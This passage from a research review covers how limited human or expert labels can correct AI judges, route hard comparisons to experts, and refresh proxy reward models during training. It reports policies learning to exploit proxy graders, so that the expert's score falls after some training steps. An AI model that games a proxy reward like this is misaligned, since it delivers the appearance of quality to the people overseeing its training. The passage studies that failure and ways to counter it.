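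When 20% of the comparisons had ground-truth labels, the trained policies predicted preferences well enough to close 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on ground truth alone. The people and their preferences in these training experiments were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well the larger models would locate errors about real users. If every model shares a mistaken belief about a group, comparisons involving that group will look safe to leave to the AI.

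### Grades or comparisons

The choice between having people grade single responses and having them compare pairs depends on which estimate the labels will correct. Comparisons can correct a win rate or a DPO loss, but correcting the share of responses that are safe requires grades of single responses.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a trade-off between having an LLM judge compare two models' responses and having it grade each response separately. The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 pairings. Separate grading avoids this growth, but grades may miss small differences between responses, and they tend to change more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

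This suggests using comparisons for AI labels when a team expects to replace its judge. It isn't evidence that people are better at comparing responses than at grading them. A study of human labels would need to give both formats the same total rater time, since each comparison requires reading two responses.

### Refreshing the proxy during training

Correction and routing usually work with a fixed set of responses, so they don't address the over-optimisation that can develop as training changes the policy. Ye and Benton address it by collecting new labels during training. They train against a proxy, get expert feedback on the latest policy's responses, update the proxy and continue training.

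The policy in the short-story experiment was Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert and judged plans for alignment experiments written by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Each proxy started as a copy of the model it was grading.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using about 100,000 graded responses. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain each method with less expert feedback recovered. A proxy with no expert feedback recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans, if training stopped before the expert's score fell.

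The updates that needed the fewest expert labels changed only the proxy's prompt. A language model read ten examples of the expert's grading and wrote a rubric for the proxy to follow. For stories, the rubric recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 50 times fewer expert samples. For plans, it also recovered about 35%, which was no better than the original prompt. Revising the rubric further helped little in either case.

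Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written reports and scores worked much better. For Qwen3-8B, it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For Haiku 4.5, it recovered all of the gain with 10 times fewer. The smallest schedule for Qwen3-8B started with 3,000 expert reports and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps.

That is still a lot of expert work. Judging from the savings, the 80% result needs about 7,500 reports in total. At 20 minutes per report, a human expert would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A much smaller set may not help, because fine-tuning on a small number of reports initially made the Qwen proxy agree less with the expert.

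Another test suggests that the new labels improved the proxy and didn't just allow the run to continue. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen policy with proxies from different rounds. The proxies all agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's responses, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better. Training with the second-round or third-round proxy recovered the full gain, while training with the first-round proxy did not. The later proxies used more labels as well as newer ones, so the test doesn't separate the effects of quantity and recency.

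### Written feedback and scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest fine-tuning schedule. In every round, the expert's score started to fall within 200 steps. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy soon learned new ways to exploit it.

One explanation is that a score doesn't show why it was given. Suppose a story with a clever twist and three clichés gets 55 out of 100. A proxy given only the score might learn that twists are bad or that the story was too long. A written report that lists the clichés rules out those explanations, and the proxy can apply the lesson to new clichés.

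The results support this. A proxy taught only from the written criticism did as well as one taught from both the criticism and the score, recovering about 80% of the gain. However, the score-only proxy also produced a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment before grading. Some of their advantage may come from that extra reasoning rather than from the information in the feedback.

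When the team was writing prompts for the proxy, responses with the most variable proxy grades, or the largest disagreement between proxy and expert, were no more useful than random ones. This suggests that choosing which responses to send to the expert may not always help, although the test covered only small sets of examples for a prompt.

The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Claude both supplied the expert feedback and measured the gains, so the results show how efficiently a policy can learn to score well with Claude. Human experts may be less consistent and may not write thousands of such detailed reports.

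### Choosing between correction, routing and refreshing

These experiments can't show which of the three approaches works best, because the tasks differed and no people judged the final policies. But the approaches address different failures and need human labels for different responses.

| Approach | Failure it addresses | Responses to label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The AI labels are wrong in a consistent direction on average | A random sample | A small sample gives a noisy correction |
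| Routing | Errors are concentrated in certain pairs or affect certain people | Those the AI probably labels wrongly | Misses errors that the routing models share |
| Refreshing | The proxy becomes less accurate as the policy changes | The latest policy's responses | Each round needs new labels |

Human labels on a random sample from the current policy can help a team choose between collecting fresh labels for a new correction, routing some prompts to experts, and keeping an ordinary correction. Suppose the judge's win rate is 10 points too high before training and 25 points too high after 500 steps. The original correction would leave the estimate 15 points too high, so the team needs fresh labels. If the gap stays at 10 points but nearly all of it comes from medical questions, routing those to doctors would be a better use of the budget. If the 10-point gap is similar for every kind of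 prompt, routing would help little, and an ordinary correction is the cheapest choice.
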